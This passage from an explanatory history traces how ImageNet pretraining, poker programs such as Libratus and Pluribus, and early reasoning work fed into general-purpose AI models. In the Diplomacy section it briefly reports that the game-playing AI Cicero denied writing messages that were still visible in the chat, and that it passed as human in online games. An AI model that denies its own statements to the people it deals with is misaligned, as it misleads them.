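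When ImageNet's classes were split randomly into two halves, a network with its first one or two layers copied from a network trained on the other half did as well as one trained from scratch. With three copied layers it did slightly worse, and with seven it lost about 8 percentage points of accuracy. But random halves are similar tasks, since each contains on average six or seven of ImageNet's 13 kinds of cat. When one half had man-made things and the other natural ones, the loss was about 25 points.

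Some of the loss also came from separating neighbouring layers that had adjusted to each other during the original training. When the researchers froze lower layers copied from the B network and retrained the rest on B itself, accuracy still fell if they split the network in the middle. The new upper layers couldn't relearn how to work with the frozen ones.

Fine-tuning the copied layers removed both problems. The networks that started with layers from A ended up 1.6 points better on average than those trained only on B. Networks that started with layers from B trained for as long and showed no such gain, so the extra training time doesn't explain it. Transfer therefore helped even with more than half a million examples of the target task, although the two tasks were closely related.

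### Better scores and better features

Researchers spent years improving their ImageNet scores, assuming that a better score meant a more useful network. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Kornblith, Shlens and Le, 2018) tested this assumption with 16 networks on 12 other image collections, including food, pets, cars and textures. The correlation between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average result on the other collections was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 after fine-tuning, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

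Kornblith and colleagues found the 0.99 correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the accuracy of frozen features on other datasets only after retraining all the networks in the same way. With the developers' published weights, the correlation was low and not statistically significant. Some developers had used training settings that changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point but damaged the features about as much as replacing the best network with the worst. Choosing a network by its ImageNet score alone could therefore give worse features.

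ImageNet weights also helped little on some tasks. The best network recognised car models with 92.7% accuracy when trained from scratch and 93.3% when it started with ImageNet weights. For aircraft, the figures were 88.8% and 89.0%. Networks with better ImageNet scores still tended to do better on both tasks when trained from scratch, so their designs were useful beyond ImageNet.

Like ImageNet, all 12 collections consisted of pictures from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) chose six collections gathered for practical work: animals photographed by automatic cameras, eye scans, proteins under a microscope, skin lesions, diseased cassava leaves and satellite images. They fine-tuned 19 networks with ImageNet scores from 57% to 83%. Among networks scoring above 70%, a gain of 10 points on ImageNet was associated with a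 gain of about 3 points on proteins and 1 on animals, but half a point or less on the other four.

The satellite result is easy to explain because nearly all the networks were already right more than 98.5% of the time. There was still room for improvement on the eye scans. After extra work on the training data, networks of 50 and 152 layers scored 0.896 and 0.890 for agreement with clinicians, where 1 is perfect. The winning entry in a public competition used additional scans, more varied copies of the training pictures and several networks combined, and scored 0.936. Someone building such a tool would have spent their time better on improving the data than on adopting a newer ImageNet network.

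In these experiments, later improvements on the ImageNet benchmark often didn't carry over. All the networks started with ImageNet weights, so the experiments don't show how much the weights themselves helped.

It is also unclear how much the features depended on ImageNet's size and variety. Fang and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Huh and others in which training on fewer pictures and categories made the features only slightly less useful.

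### Training from scratch

*Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) tested whether ImageNet weights were necessary. The researchers, at Facebook, trained networks that started from either ImageNet weights or random ones to find and outline objects in COCO, a collection of images of everyday scenes. They scored the networks by average precision, which rises when a network finds more of the objects and makes fewer false detections.

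| Training pictures from COCO | From scratch | With ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

With 10,000 or more training pictures, starting from ImageNet weights made no real difference to the final score but shortened training. On the full collection, after a third of the longest training run, networks with ImageNet weights scored 40.3, compared with 36.8 for those without. The networks without them needed longer because they also had to learn edges and textures. Kaiming He and colleagues estimate that both approaches take about the same total computation when the original training on ImageNet is included.

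"Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training" calls the method a "historical workaround" for a shortage of data and computing power. That description is fair for a company with 100,000 labelled pictures, but less so for a hospital with 1,000. On the paper's smallest collection, training from scratch reached an average precision of only 5.4, even after tuning. Pretraining also let thousands of small groups do work they couldn't otherwise have done.

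### Captions instead of labels

General-purpose models that accept pictures usually have an image encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors for the language model. Since about 2021, developers have commonly trained these encoders on captions from the web instead of ImageNet's labels. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million pictures and their accompanying text. Training makes each picture's vector more similar to the vector of its own caption and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch. A caption such as "a whippet asleep on a red sofa" describes colour, furniture and what the dog is doing, which the label "whippet" leaves out.

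Captions remained the usual starting point in 2026. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) cites both CLIP and SigLIP 2, a multilingual encoder of the same kind from Google. On four of the six practical collections that Fang and colleagues tested, a large CLIP network outperformed every ImageNet-trained network. Some of that advantage came from its size and design. When the researchers compared networks of the same design, the caption data helped on three.

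Even caption-trained weights may not be necessary. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares two encoders for adding vision to a language model with 1.7 billion weights, the pretrained MetaCLIP and a new encoder trained along with the language model. Both versions used the same amount of computing, not counting MetaCLIP's earlier training. The new encoder did better, mainly on reading text in pictures, interpreting charts and answering questions that depend on visual detail. When the researchers also trained the language model from scratch, the two encoders did about equally well. This resembles what He and colleagues found with COCO, though one small model is limited evidence about the largest systems.

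Labelled ImageNet data therefore has little direct role in training encoders of this type, though some of its pictures are probably in the web collections without their labels. ImageNet is still useful as a test, and weights trained on it are a sensible starting point for a project with few pictures and little computing power.

### Processors, designs and people

In 2011, a Swiss group won a contest for recognising traffic signs with convolutional networks trained on graphics processors. But ImageNet was much larger and better known, and AlexNet's lead of almost ten points in 2012 was hard to dismiss as luck or careful tuning. Fang and colleagues call the success of large convolutional networks on graphics processors the key finding of ImageNet's early years. The ImageNet contest had 21 teams in its first three years combined. It had 24 in 2013 alone, and most of those used this approach.

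A shared benchmark made the result convincing, because every team had the same training pictures and none had the test answers. *Academic competitions* (2023) describes the contest as a catalyst and test bed for ideas such as dropout and residual connections, not their cause. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer only has to learn what to change. These connections made much deeper networks trainable and helped a Microsoft team win in 2015. The transformer, introduced two years later, used them throughout, so today's language models contain a component that proved effective on ImageNet.

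The practice of pretraining a model once and fine-tuning it for many tasks also spread to language. In 2018, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder proposed a general way to fine-tune language models, citing the success of fine-tuning in computer vision. But language researchers were already reusing word vectors and might have reached the same practice without that example.

Google hired the three Toronto researchers in 2013 by buying their start-up. One of them, Sutskever, co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and later co-wrote the papers on GPT-2, GPT-3 and CLIP. Andrej Karpathy, who helped run the ImageNet contest as a student at Stanford, joined OpenAI at its founding and then led the vision team for Tesla's driver-assistance system.

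Trained weights are the best-measured contribution of this work, and they were very useful in computer vision for several years. They mattered much less to general-purpose AI, because GPT-3 and similar language models didn't use them and newer image encoders don't need them. The work probably helped most by showing that a large network trained on graphics processors could beat features researchers had spent decades designing by hand. This persuaded companies to pay for bigger networks and hire people who could build them. Speech researchers were getting good results with neural networks at about the same time, so the shift to large networks would likely have come within a few years without ImageNet.

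## Poker programs and reasoning at answer time

Poker is more a test problem than an application. Researchers chose it because each side knows something the other doesn't, a difficulty that also occurs in auctions, pricing and computer security. The case still belongs in this history because universities did most of the work, largely with public money, and produced programs that played poker extremely well but did nothing else.

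Noam Brown built the two best-known poker programs with Tuomas Sandholm, his doctoral supervisor at Carnegie Mellon. He later helped build OpenAI's first reasoning model, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. He says the poker work taught him how much a system can gain by computing when it makes a decision instead of relying only on its training.

### Learning from regret

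In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to anyone who notices, but one who picks each option at random a third of the time can't be beaten on average. If both players do this, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy won't lose on average against any opponent, provided the rules favour neither side. In poker, such a strategy has to bluff, but only some of the time.

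In 2007 researchers at the University of Alberta introduced counterfactual regret minimisation, a way to approach an equilibrium through self-play. The program starts by playing at random against itself. After each hand it works out what every alternative to its decisions would have earned. For each alternative it keeps a running total, called regret, of how much more or less that action would have earned than its strategy did on average. In the next hand it chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets (Tammelin, 2014, *Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+*).

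Suppose that at some decision the regrets are 4 for raising, 1 for calling (matching the bet) and −2 for folding. The negative regret counts as zero and the other two add up to 5, so the program raises with probability 4/5 = 0.8, calls with probability 0.2 and never folds. In the next simulated hand, raising would lose 1 chip from this point on, calling would win 3, and folding would win or lose nothing. The strategy's average result is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 3 = −0.2. Raising does 0.8 worse than this average, calling 3.2 better and folding 0.2 better. Adding these differences to the old regrets gives 3.2, 4.2 and −1.8, so the program will now raise 43% of the time and call 57%.

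A single update may well be a mistake, since it depends on a few cards. But over many hands, the average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium in any two-player game of this kind.

By 2015 the Alberta group and Tammelin had used a faster version to solve two-player limit hold'em almost perfectly. That game has fixed bet sizes and about 10¹³ decision points. No-limit hold'em, where players can bet any amount they have, has about 10¹⁶¹, far too many to visit even once. Programs therefore solved a smaller version of the game that treated a $101 bet like a $100 bet and grouped similar hands. The result, called a blueprint, was a complete but coarse strategy.

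### Solving the current situation again

A chess program can improve on its general knowledge by searching ahead from the current position without considering how that position arose. In poker, the earlier play matters. In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) use a game about a coin to explain why.

Anna sees how the coin lands, but Ben doesn't. She can sell the coin, which earns her $0.50 for heads and costs her $0.50 for tails, or she can let Ben guess. If he guesses, she wins $1 when he is wrong and loses $1 when he is right. Ben's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time. Heads then earns Anna $0.50 on average whether she sells the coin or lets him guess, and tails costs her $0.50 on average either way, so she can't profit from what she knows.

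Swapping the two selling prices leaves the guessing game unchanged, but Ben should then guess heads 75% of the time. His best strategy depends on the value of an option that Anna didn't take, so a program that analysed only the guessing game couldn't find it.

Libratus, the program Brown and Sandholm completed for a 2017 match, handled this by including the untaken options in its calculation. Once a hand reached the third of its four betting rounds, or sooner if little of the game was left, Libratus solved the rest of it again in much finer detail. For each hand the opponent might hold, the calculation let the opponent stop and collect what that hand would have earned against the blueprint. The new strategy therefore had to be about as good as the blueprint against every possible hand. If the opponent bet an amount missing from the blueprint, Libratus solved the situation again with that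 amount included.

Brown and Sandholm, in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker* (2018), measured the benefit in three small forms of poker. They calculated how much each strategy would lose to the worst possible opponent, compared with perfect play, in thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a forced opening bet.)

| Computation during play | Small two-round game | Large two-round game | Three-round game |
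|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 41.3 | 346 |
| Assumes the opponent has followed the blueprint | 5.5 | 397 | 79.3 |
| Offers the opponent the alternative | 22.6 | 9.8 | 72.6 |

The simpler method did best in one game, but in another it made the strategy almost ten times easier to exploit than it was without search. Search during play helped reliably only when the program also accounted for the rest of the game.

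### Libratus and Pluribus against professionals

Claudico, an earlier Carnegie Mellon program, lost to four professionals over 80,000 hands in 2015. In January 2017, Libratus played four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em for a $200,000 prize pool and beat each of them over 20 days. At night, it worked out responses to bet sizes the professionals had used often.

Its successor, Pluribus, played the six-player game in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing, and regret minimisation may not find such a strategy. Brown and Sandholm used regret minimisation anyway and judged the program by its results.

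| | Libratus | Pluribus |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | Four professionals, one at a time | Thirteen professionals, five at a time |
| Hands | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| Winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind | 147 | 48 |
| Computing to prepare the strategy | About 15 million core hours | 12,400 core hours |
| Processor cores during play | 1,400 | 28 |

The computing figures come from Carnegie Mellon University. A core hour is one processor core running for one hour, and Pluribus's preparation would have cost about $144 on rented computers. Pluribus needed less computing than Libratus partly because it looked only a few moves ahead, while Libratus always calculated to the end of the hand. Beyond those moves, Pluribus assumed that each player might continue in any of four ways, such as folding more often or raising more often. Its searches took between 1 and 33 seconds each.

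Libratus's win was too large to put down to luck. The evidence for Pluribus is weaker, though its two trials together are fairly convincing. For the first, Brown and Sandholm's *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019) reports a margin of 48 with a standard error of 25, even after a statistical correction for lucky cards. The paper gives a p-value of 0.028 from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. In the second trial, two other professionals each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, and the program won by 32 with a standard error of 15.

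Brown said in Scientific American's *Humans Fold* (2019) that the team would "close the books on poker". Sandholm had founded two companies that licensed the technology, and researchers elsewhere extended it to more games. *Student of Games* (2021) presents a single algorithm for games with and without hidden information. But the poker methods depend on listing every hand an opponent could hold. Two-card poker has 1,326 possible hands, whereas the hidden pieces in the board game Stratego can be arranged in far too many ways to list. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the recent superhuman results in Stratego to self-play reinforcement learning combined with search during play. Other people could reuse the poker method, as they could MYCIN's inference engine, but the stored poker strategy was of no use in another game.

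### What computation during play was worth

In the full game, Libratus's blueprint alone was about equal to Baby Tartanian8, the strongest earlier program, losing by 8 thousandths of a big blind per hand with a margin of error of 15. With search, Libratus won by 63 thousandths, with a margin of error of 28.

Brown gave the lecture *Stanford CS25* before OpenAI released a reasoning model. In it, he said that adding search in a medium-sized poker game cut the possible loss to about a seventh, while making the stored strategy 100 times larger only halved it. He extended that trend to estimate that matching search would take a strategy about 100,000 times larger.

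His rounded figures imply about 400,000, because cutting something to a seventh takes 2.8 halvings and 100^2.8 is about 400,000. Both numbers are extrapolations far beyond any strategy that anyone built. They also cover only the size of the stored strategy and leave out the computing that search needs. The measured sevenfold improvement is much better evidence than the 100,000 figure.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the trade-off more carefully. He used a version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learns board games by playing against itself, to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. In Hex, two players each try to connect their own sides of the board. On the largest board, he then varied how many positions, from 1 to 512, each network could examine before a move.

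Ten times as much computation in training could replace about 15 times as much during play. For example, a network that examines 150 positions per move would play about as well as one that examines 10 but had ten times the training. At that rate, going from 1 position to 512 is equivalent to about 200 times as much training, which is a large gain but far less than 100,000 times.

Jones had expected the same improvement to take much less computation during play than during training, since a program has to find a good move in only one position during play, while training has to prepare it for all of them. The better choice depends on how much the system will be used. Someone who needs one excellent move is better off using more computation during play, but a company answering a billion questions saves money by training more.

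Jones credits Jared Kaplan with suggesting this experiment. Kaplan had led a well-known study of how language models improve with size, so at least one prominent language model researcher was already interested in the trade-off by 2021. The experiment used a board game without hidden information.

### Brown's route to o1

While still finishing Pluribus, Brown joined Facebook's AI laboratory, now part of Meta. His next large project there was Cicero, a program for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and then reveal their moves at the same time. Cicero's builders combined self-play with training on about 50,000 games between people, because programs that learned only from one another would not have learned to negotiate in English.

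Cicero's two main parts were a planning program, which predicted what the other players would do and chose moves, and a small language model, which wrote messages to fit the plan. In 2022 it played 40 online games against 82 people without being exposed as a program. In *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, a 2025 interview with Latent Space, Brown recalls that Cicero sometimes denied having written messages that were still visible in the chat. The other players apparently assumed they were playing with someone who was tired or drunk. Cicero's planning was about moves on a map, and its language model couldn't have used it to solve an equation.

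In February 2023, while still at Meta, Brown complained in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that developers were making language models ever larger while "the inference cost is still fixed". Inference is the computation a model does when it answers. He said that the methods for poker and Go were specific to their games and that a general method would bring huge gains. He moved to OpenAI later that year and worked on o1, which the company released in September 2024.

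Looking back, Brown told Latent Space that in poker, Diplomacy and the card game Hanabi, "having the models think before acting made a huge difference in performance." He has a stake in this claim, because his earlier career looks more important if it is true. But it is more credible because he was already arguing for the idea in the 2023 interview, before o1 existed.

Some of what Brown says also suggests that poker shouldn't get too much credit. Over a meal in late 2021, he told Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that a general method of reasoning would take a long time to find. Sutskever thought it might not be so hard, and Brown later learned that OpenAI was already working on it. He also says that many of his colleagues were interested in reasoning and reinforcement learning because they expected to run out of training text and wanted models to learn more from less data.

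### Other roots of reasoning models

OpenAI had already measured the value of extra computation at answer time for language models in 2021, about two years before Brown arrived. Karl Cobbe and colleagues there trained a verifier, a second network that judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. The language model wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the program returned the one the verifier rated highest. With this help, a model with 6 billion weights did slightly better than one with 175 billion that answered once. Brown had seen the same kind of trade-off in poker between model size and computation at answer time.

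In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google introduced step-by-step prompting. They put a few worked solutions in the prompt so that the model would write out its own steps before answering. This raised the accuracy of PaLM, their largest model, on a set of school problems from 18% to 57% without further training. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation and a place to keep intermediate results.

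Researchers also found that models could learn from their own solutions. In STaR, a 2022 method by Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford and Google, the model writes a step-by-step solution to each problem. A program keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, trains the model on them and repeats the process. People must supply the correct answers, but they don't have to write the reasoning.

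A cruder method is to generate many solutions and choose the most common answer. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, notes that this raised the score of Google's Minerva model from 33.6% to 50.3% on a benchmark of competition problems, but that the score stopped improving before 100 solutions. Generating more solutions doesn't help if the model usually makes the same mistake, because the most common answer will still be wrong.

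OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve o1's written reasoning. The company reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems in a mathematics competition, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o, and that accuracy rose with both more training and more time per answer. OpenAI didn't publish the training method in detail, so outsiders can't tell exactly which earlier ideas it used.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an experimental model from early 2025, is a better-documented example. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier, using 16 answers to each question. The answers became longer and more accurate as training went on. DeepSeek had also tried Monte Carlo tree search, the method AlphaGo used to look ahead, but couldn't make it work well at scale.

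### A game tree and a written argument

Poker search and a language model's reasoning both use computation on the problem at hand, but in very different ways. A poker program has a complete list of legal actions and the exact payoff of each outcome. It builds a tree of possible continuations and calculates a probability for each action with every hand it could hold, including hands it doesn't have, so that its bets don't reveal its cards. People wrote the search procedure, which is separate from the stored strategy.

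A reasoning model writes one long text. It may try an approach, find a contradiction and start again, which resembles search. But it has no list of legal next steps, and usually no exact way to score a half-finished argument. It can also misstate a fact early and base many later steps on it. It learns to check and backtrack during training, and the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer.

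In *Stanford CS25*, Brown connects poker programs to o1 by using "search" for any method that gets better results from more computation, and he counts step-by-step prompting as something similar. Poker programs and o1 share a principle by that definition, but it is so broad that it also covers chess programs, which were searching ahead decades before Libratus. Brown says that poker researchers had been slow to take up search, partly because the rules of their annual competition limited computing during play.

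Extra thinking time also doesn't help a model that knows too little. Brown told Latent Space that reasoning training would have done almost nothing for GPT-2, and compared it to asking a pigeon to think hard about chess. Reasoning models get their broad ability mainly from pretraining on text, to which poker research contributed nothing.

Poker very probably shaped what Brown chose to work on, and he may have helped OpenAI recognise early results as important and invest in them. He says the results convinced him around October or November 2023, when colleagues still disagreed about how much computing power to give the work. But prompting, verifiers and training models on their own solutions developed without poker, and OpenAI was already pursuing reasoning. Without Libratus, reasoning models would probably have arrived at about the same time, or a little later.

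### Answer-time computation in late 2026

By late 2026, using more computation at answer time is a major way to get better results from a leading model, alongside more training. Brown says that o1 worked for seconds, its successor o3 worked for minutes, and an OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours. Software that calls models repeatedly can now keep them working on one task for days or weeks.

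In *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, notes on the same lecture, Liu explains that developers can run this computation in sequence or in parallel. A single long chain of reasoning can build on its own results, but the user has to wait for it. Separate attempts can run at once but may all repeat the same error. A third option, closer to what game programs do, is to branch into several lines of reasoning and use a verifier to direct more computation to the promising ones.

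A benchmark score therefore means little unless readers know how much was spent to get it. Brown says this also applies to safety tests, because testers usually spend less than $100 on a model's answers, while a government that wanted to misuse the model could spend $10 million. He works for a company that sells this computation, but his point about tests doesn't depend on that.

Longer reasoning also has limits. It can't recover a date of birth that the model never learned, and an experiment with a model that works for three weeks takes at least three weeks. Some decisions can't wait even a few seconds. Pluribus could take 20 seconds over a hand of poker, but the car on the cone course kept moving while the models reasoned.

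## What the cases share and where they differ

The poker programs stayed narrow, as did nearly every other system in this history. The table's last column shows the time from the first system to the first general-purpose model known to use something from it, counting GPT-2 as the first general-purpose language model.

| Case | Job | Where it began | What it passed on | Did the system itself become more general? | Who scaled the result | Years to use in a general model |
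|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | Advising on infections | Stanford | Method (the inference engine) | No | Nobody | No known use |
| CALO | Assisting in an office | SRI | Software framework, people | No, Siri did less | Apple | No known use |
| ALVINN | Steering a van | Carnegie Mellon | Method, by way of DAgger | Slightly, with a new network for each type of road | Alibaba, DeepSeek and others | 37 (1988 to Qwen, 2025) |
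| Driverless cars | Driving | Munich, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford | People and money, within the driving industry | Only within driving | Google | No known use |
| TRPO and PPO | None (simulated robots and games) | Berkeley | Method, people | No | OpenAI | 7 (2015 to InstructGPT, 2022) |
| Speech recognition | Transcribing | Carnegie Mellon, IBM | Method (the language model), data, people | No, but one component did | Google, OpenAI | About 41 (1978 to GPT-2, 2019) |
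| Neural translation | Translating | Montreal | Method (attention) | No | Google, OpenAI | 5 (2014 to GPT-2, 2019) |
| ImageNet networks | Sorting photographs | Princeton, Stanford, Toronto | Weights, benchmark, methods, people, money | Partly, within pictures | Google, OpenAI | 7 (2012 to GPT-2, 2019) |
| Poker programs | Playing poker | Alberta, Carnegie Mellon | People, an idea | No | OpenAI | 7 (2017 to o1, 2024), if poker mattered |

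None of these systems itself grew into a general model. Image networks came closest, but only for tasks that involved pictures. The language model became general only after other researchers replaced its word counts with a neural network. These systems mostly contributed methods to general models. Companies scaled all of this work, and some of it also started outside universities, since IBM was building speech recognisers at the same time as Carnegie Mellon.

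A system's success at its own job is a poor guide to what it contributed to general AI capability. RALPH made the long drive across America, but language models inherited an idea that goes back to ALVINN. Driverless cars are now a working product, but their success has not so far helped other robots cope with unstructured surroundings. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, calls the cars a notable exception among robots, most of which still struggle in such surroundings.

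The table can't show whether ideas now spread faster than they did from speech recognition, even though the recent gaps are five to seven years. A program from 2017 had only seven years to influence a model from 2024, so a forty-year gap wasn't possible. The starting dates are also debatable. The gap for translation would be 32 years if it were counted from IBM's first work in 1987 instead of from attention.

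### Why some tasks led to breadth

A method is easy to reuse if it doesn't depend on the subject matter, but reusing it doesn't make the resulting systems broad. PPO is independent of subject matter in this way, while RALPH's search for stripes along a road is not. MYCIN's engine was also independent of its subject, yet every adviser built on it stayed narrow.

The breadth of a network's abilities seems to depend on how varied its training signal is. Information about almost any subject can help a network predict web text, but little besides information about the road helps it steer a vehicle. Training on ImageNet's 1,000 categories falls somewhere in between, producing features that worked for many kinds of pictures but did little for language.

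The amount of data matters, but it is a poor predictor of how broad a system's abilities will be. Waymo has recordings from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, and Libratus could play as many poker hands against itself as computing time allowed, yet both systems are narrow. Varied data isn't enough either, since IBM's trigram models learned from ordinary English and stayed narrow.

This explanation fits the nine cases, but one can nearly always be found when the outcomes are already known. Predicting video is a better test because its outcome is still open. If the explanation is right, models trained this way should become broadly capable, because the signal is varied, recordings are plentiful, and the method doesn't depend on what the camera filmed. Stanford HAI reports that some video models are beginning to learn how the physical world works, which mildly supports the explanation.

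### What a fair sample would look like

These nine projects are famous because something came of them. MYCIN and CALO have no known use in general models, but MYCIN is famous for its success in a blinded test and CALO for leading to Siri. The cases can therefore show how a contribution reaches a general model, but not how often that happens. Six of the nine (67%) contributed something to a general model, but if the same decades also had 600 forgotten projects that contributed nothing, the true rate would be about 1%.

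A fair sample would start from a list of applied AI projects compiled when they were funded, such as every project DARPA began in 1985. Researchers would decide in advance what counted as a contribution to general AI capability, then follow all the projects, including the failures, for several decades. Nobody seems to have done this for AI, but there are partial substitutes.

The best-known example is a chart in the National Academies' *Information Technology Innovation* (2020). Earlier versions date back to 1995, and people call it the "tire tracks" chart because of its parallel lines. Red lines show university research, most of it federally funded. Blue lines show company research, and green lines show products. Arrows show where ideas, people or software moved between them. The chart is good evidence that research often comes decades before the industry that depends on it.

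The chart doesn't show how often research succeeds, however. A committee picked the examples, and the National Academies acknowledge that the chart is incomplete. Mark Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, explains that an earlier version marked when industries such as personal computers passed $1 billion and then $10 billion in yearly revenue. A chart like that leaves out research that led to no industry. The chart also follows research into products, and a profitable product may not contribute anything to general AI.

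Reviews of DARPA come closer to a fair sample. In *Transitioning DARPA Technology*, Richardson, Larriva and Tennyson listed 124 programmes whose results had passed to users, which has the same bias as the chart. But they also selected 18 projects that DARPA started in the 1991 fiscal year, without regard to success, and followed each until it delivered something, failed or moved to further development with one of the armed services. This is the right design, though 18 projects from all the fields DARPA funds would include few in AI.

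The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made a larger attempt, reviewing 150 DARPA programmes completed between 2010 and 2014. GAO (2015) concluded that it couldn't reliably report how many had passed their technology on, because DARPA defined and assessed this inconsistently. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2015) gives the example of a project to keep algae and barnacles off ships. DARPA counted it as a success because it had gone on to further development, while the auditors counted it as a failure because its funding had ended. The review also covered only programmes that DARPA had completed successfully, so the worst failures were missing.

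Even a perfect count of this kind would miss effects that take decades to appear. An auditor in 1993 could reasonably have called the cancelled Autonomous Land Vehicle a failure, but the idea that Carnegie Mellon, one of its subcontractors, developed for ALVINN did not reach large language models until the 2020s.

Researchers can also work backwards from general models. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) takes techniques used in the ten largest publicly documented language models of the time and traces each to the publication that first introduced it and to the authors' employers. This approach avoids starting from famous applications, but it considers only techniques that succeeded. It can also miss an older source in another field, because it follows only citations from a survey of language models and from the papers on the models.

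### Duplicate discovery

In most cases, someone else might soon have found the same thing. For example, Baker and IBM worked on speech in parallel, and a Swiss group used convolutional networks on graphics processors before AlexNet.

These discoveries weren't fully independent. The groups read the same journals and got faster computers at about the same time, which may explain why their successes came close together. That makes any single project less important, but may make the public funding behind the whole field more important.

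Rediscovering an idea can also take a long time. The National Academies describe how companies developed virtual machines in the 1960s so that many people could share one computer. Academics reinvented the idea in the 1990s to run several software environments on one microprocessor, and cloud computing now relies on it. Some of that thirty-year delay was probably harmless, since cheap microprocessors had to exist before anyone needed to divide one up. But the example suggests that if one group had missed an idea, another would not necessarily have found it within a year or two.

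### How much rests on the transformer

Duplicate discovery matters more if a few innovations account for most of the progress. In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms cut the computation needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find where this gain came from.

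The team, mostly at MIT, trained small transformers, replaced modern components with older versions, and measured how much more computation the network needed to predict text equally well. Most components made a difference of less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped, so all the changes since the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one word at a time, together reduced the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9, compared with the 21.7 obtained by multiplying their separate figures.

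The transformer itself behaved differently, because its advantage over the LSTM grew with the amount of training. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a modest standard of prediction and a 29th to reach a stricter one. Gundlach and colleagues extended this trend to the training budgets of 2023:

- Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer cut the computation by a factor of 352.
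- A better balance between the size of the network and the amount of text, which developers call Chinchilla scaling, cut it by a further factor of 3.7.
- All the other improvements together cut it by a factor of 2.6.

The total is about 3,360. Since the gains multiply, the transformer's share has to be worked out with logarithms:

log 352 / log 3,360 ≈ 2.55 / 3.53 ≈ 72%

Adding Chinchilla scaling raises the share to 88%. But Ho and colleagues estimated a total of 22,000, so 3,360 leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. The transformer would account for about 59% of the full 22,000.

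The factor of 352 is extrapolated from much smaller networks. The largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights, about one six-thousandth as many as GPT-3, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning large LSTMs. Transformers and Chinchilla scaling together still account for most of the gain even if the measured difference in trend is 25% too high or too low. The study also leaves out better training data and reinforcement learning, and it measures how much compute a network needs to learn to predict text, which is only part of what makes a model general.

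The transformer built on attention and residual connections from earlier work, so even if the 72% is right, most progress did not necessarily depend on one team at Google. The LSTM was also not the transformer's closest alternative in 2017, and convolutional networks might have achieved some of the same gain.

These results are discouraging for university laboratories with small budgets. If a design saves a factor of 8 in a small experiment and a factor of hundreds at full size, a group that can run only small experiments may not recognise which of its ideas is important. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is more encouraging. It lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and estimates that researchers could have developed half of them with at most eight of Nvidia's H100 AI processors, which many universities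 can afford. But this count treats all innovations as equally important, and Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the ones they tested saved little.

### Models from companies, papers from universities

Stanford HAI uses a list of notable models kept by the research organisation Epoch AI. Companies alone produced 87 of the 95 models from 2025, companies and universities together produced five, universities alone produced one, and two came from elsewhere. Epoch AI chooses the models by hand, partly for record results, which are expensive to achieve, so a small university model that introduced a useful method could easily be missing.

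By contrast, universities wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies wrote 11%. Companies contributed 17 of the year's 100 most cited papers in 2021 and 6 in 2024. The drop probably reflects secrecy more than the quality of company research, as developers of 80 of the 95 notable models kept their training code private.

Researchers have also moved towards companies. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, linked publication records to US Census data on the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. In 2021 the best-paid 1% earned about $1.9 million in industry and $392,000 at universities, in 2015 dollars. After 2017, the year of the transformer paper, more researchers under 40 left for large, old companies, while the rate of moves to other firms stayed the same.

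These moves reduce what other people can learn from the research. Akcigit and colleagues compared researchers who went to a company with similar ones who changed universities, so that everyone had chosen to move. Three years later, those in companies were publishing about 65% fewer papers than those who changed universities and filing over six times as many patents, though few had held patents before.

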